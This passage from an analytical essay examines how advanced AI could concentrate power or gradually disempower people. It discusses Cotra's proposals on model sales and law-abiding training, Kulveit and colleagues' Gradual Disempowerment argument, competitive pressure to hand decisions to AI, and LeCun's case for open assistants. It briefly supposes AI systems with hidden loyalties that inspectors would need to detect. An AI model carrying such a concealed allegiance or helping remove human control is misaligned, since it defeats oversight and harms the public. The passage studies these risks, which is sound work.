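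Slate Star Codex doubted in 2015 that this danger justified sharing AI with everyone. A government would probably act once it noticed a company with a quarter of its own power, so a company could win only by advancing too fast for anyone to respond. In that case, other people's copies of last month's system would not help much either. The essay adds that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons and mostly did not exploit its advantage. That precedent is only mildly reassuring, because the American monopoly lasted four years and nuclear bombs did not help their owner design better bombs, whereas a leading AI system might extend its own lead.

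Cotra considers keeping several companies equally advanced, but says that a close race leaves each company less time for safety work and that nobody knows how to keep them even. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules.

The first rule would narrow the gap between internal and public models, as premise 1 requires. It would also put the most dangerous capabilities on sale as soon as they existed, removing the preparation time that AISI values. Selling first to governments and operators of essential services would be a reasonable compromise, though it would leave everyone else dependent on them. The second rule has no such drawback, and it would make a coup harder whether there were one leading system or ten, provided that inspectors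 could detect a hidden loyalty.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Even if all five premises held, with every system obeying its holder, none colluding and no holder dominating, people could still lose control, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions need people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI does these things more cheaply, that need disappears and people lose much of their influence. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. Those companies can also spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them.

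Competition between loyal systems could speed up the handover of decisions to AI. If one trading firm lets its AI system decide within a minute while a rival waits a day for a manager's approval, the first can make 1,440 decisions in the time the second takes to make one. The second firm's owners may prefer human judgement, but they will probably give it up or go out of business. Armies facing each other would be under the same pressure. The balance of power between AI systems would then push every holder to hand over decisions, and no holder could safely stop alone.

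LeCun fears a related loss of influence. In the speech that Belshaw reproduces, he warns that AI assistants will soon supply most of what people read and hear, and that leaving them to a handful of American and Chinese companies would endanger democracy. He proposes a wide choice of open systems. That would help against biased information, but people could still find that nobody needed their work.

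One weakness in the argument is that people can keep influence without being economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have a great deal of political power. Citizens could likewise keep control over AI by owning shares in automated companies or passing laws that reserve certain decisions for people. Loyal assistants could also warn them of what they were giving up. But pensioners rely on younger workers who expect to grow old themselves, and on human officials and soldiers. Nobody has tested whether votes and property rights would last in a state whose officials and soldiers were machines.

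A slow loss of this kind would not count as overpowering humanity while people were giving up decisions willingly and could still take them back. It would count if people tried together to take them back and failed, perhaps because no one remembered how to run the power grid or because the systems' owners refused. Governments could find out how close they were to losing that ability by making an agency work without its AI systems for a week, much as hospitals practise for power cuts.
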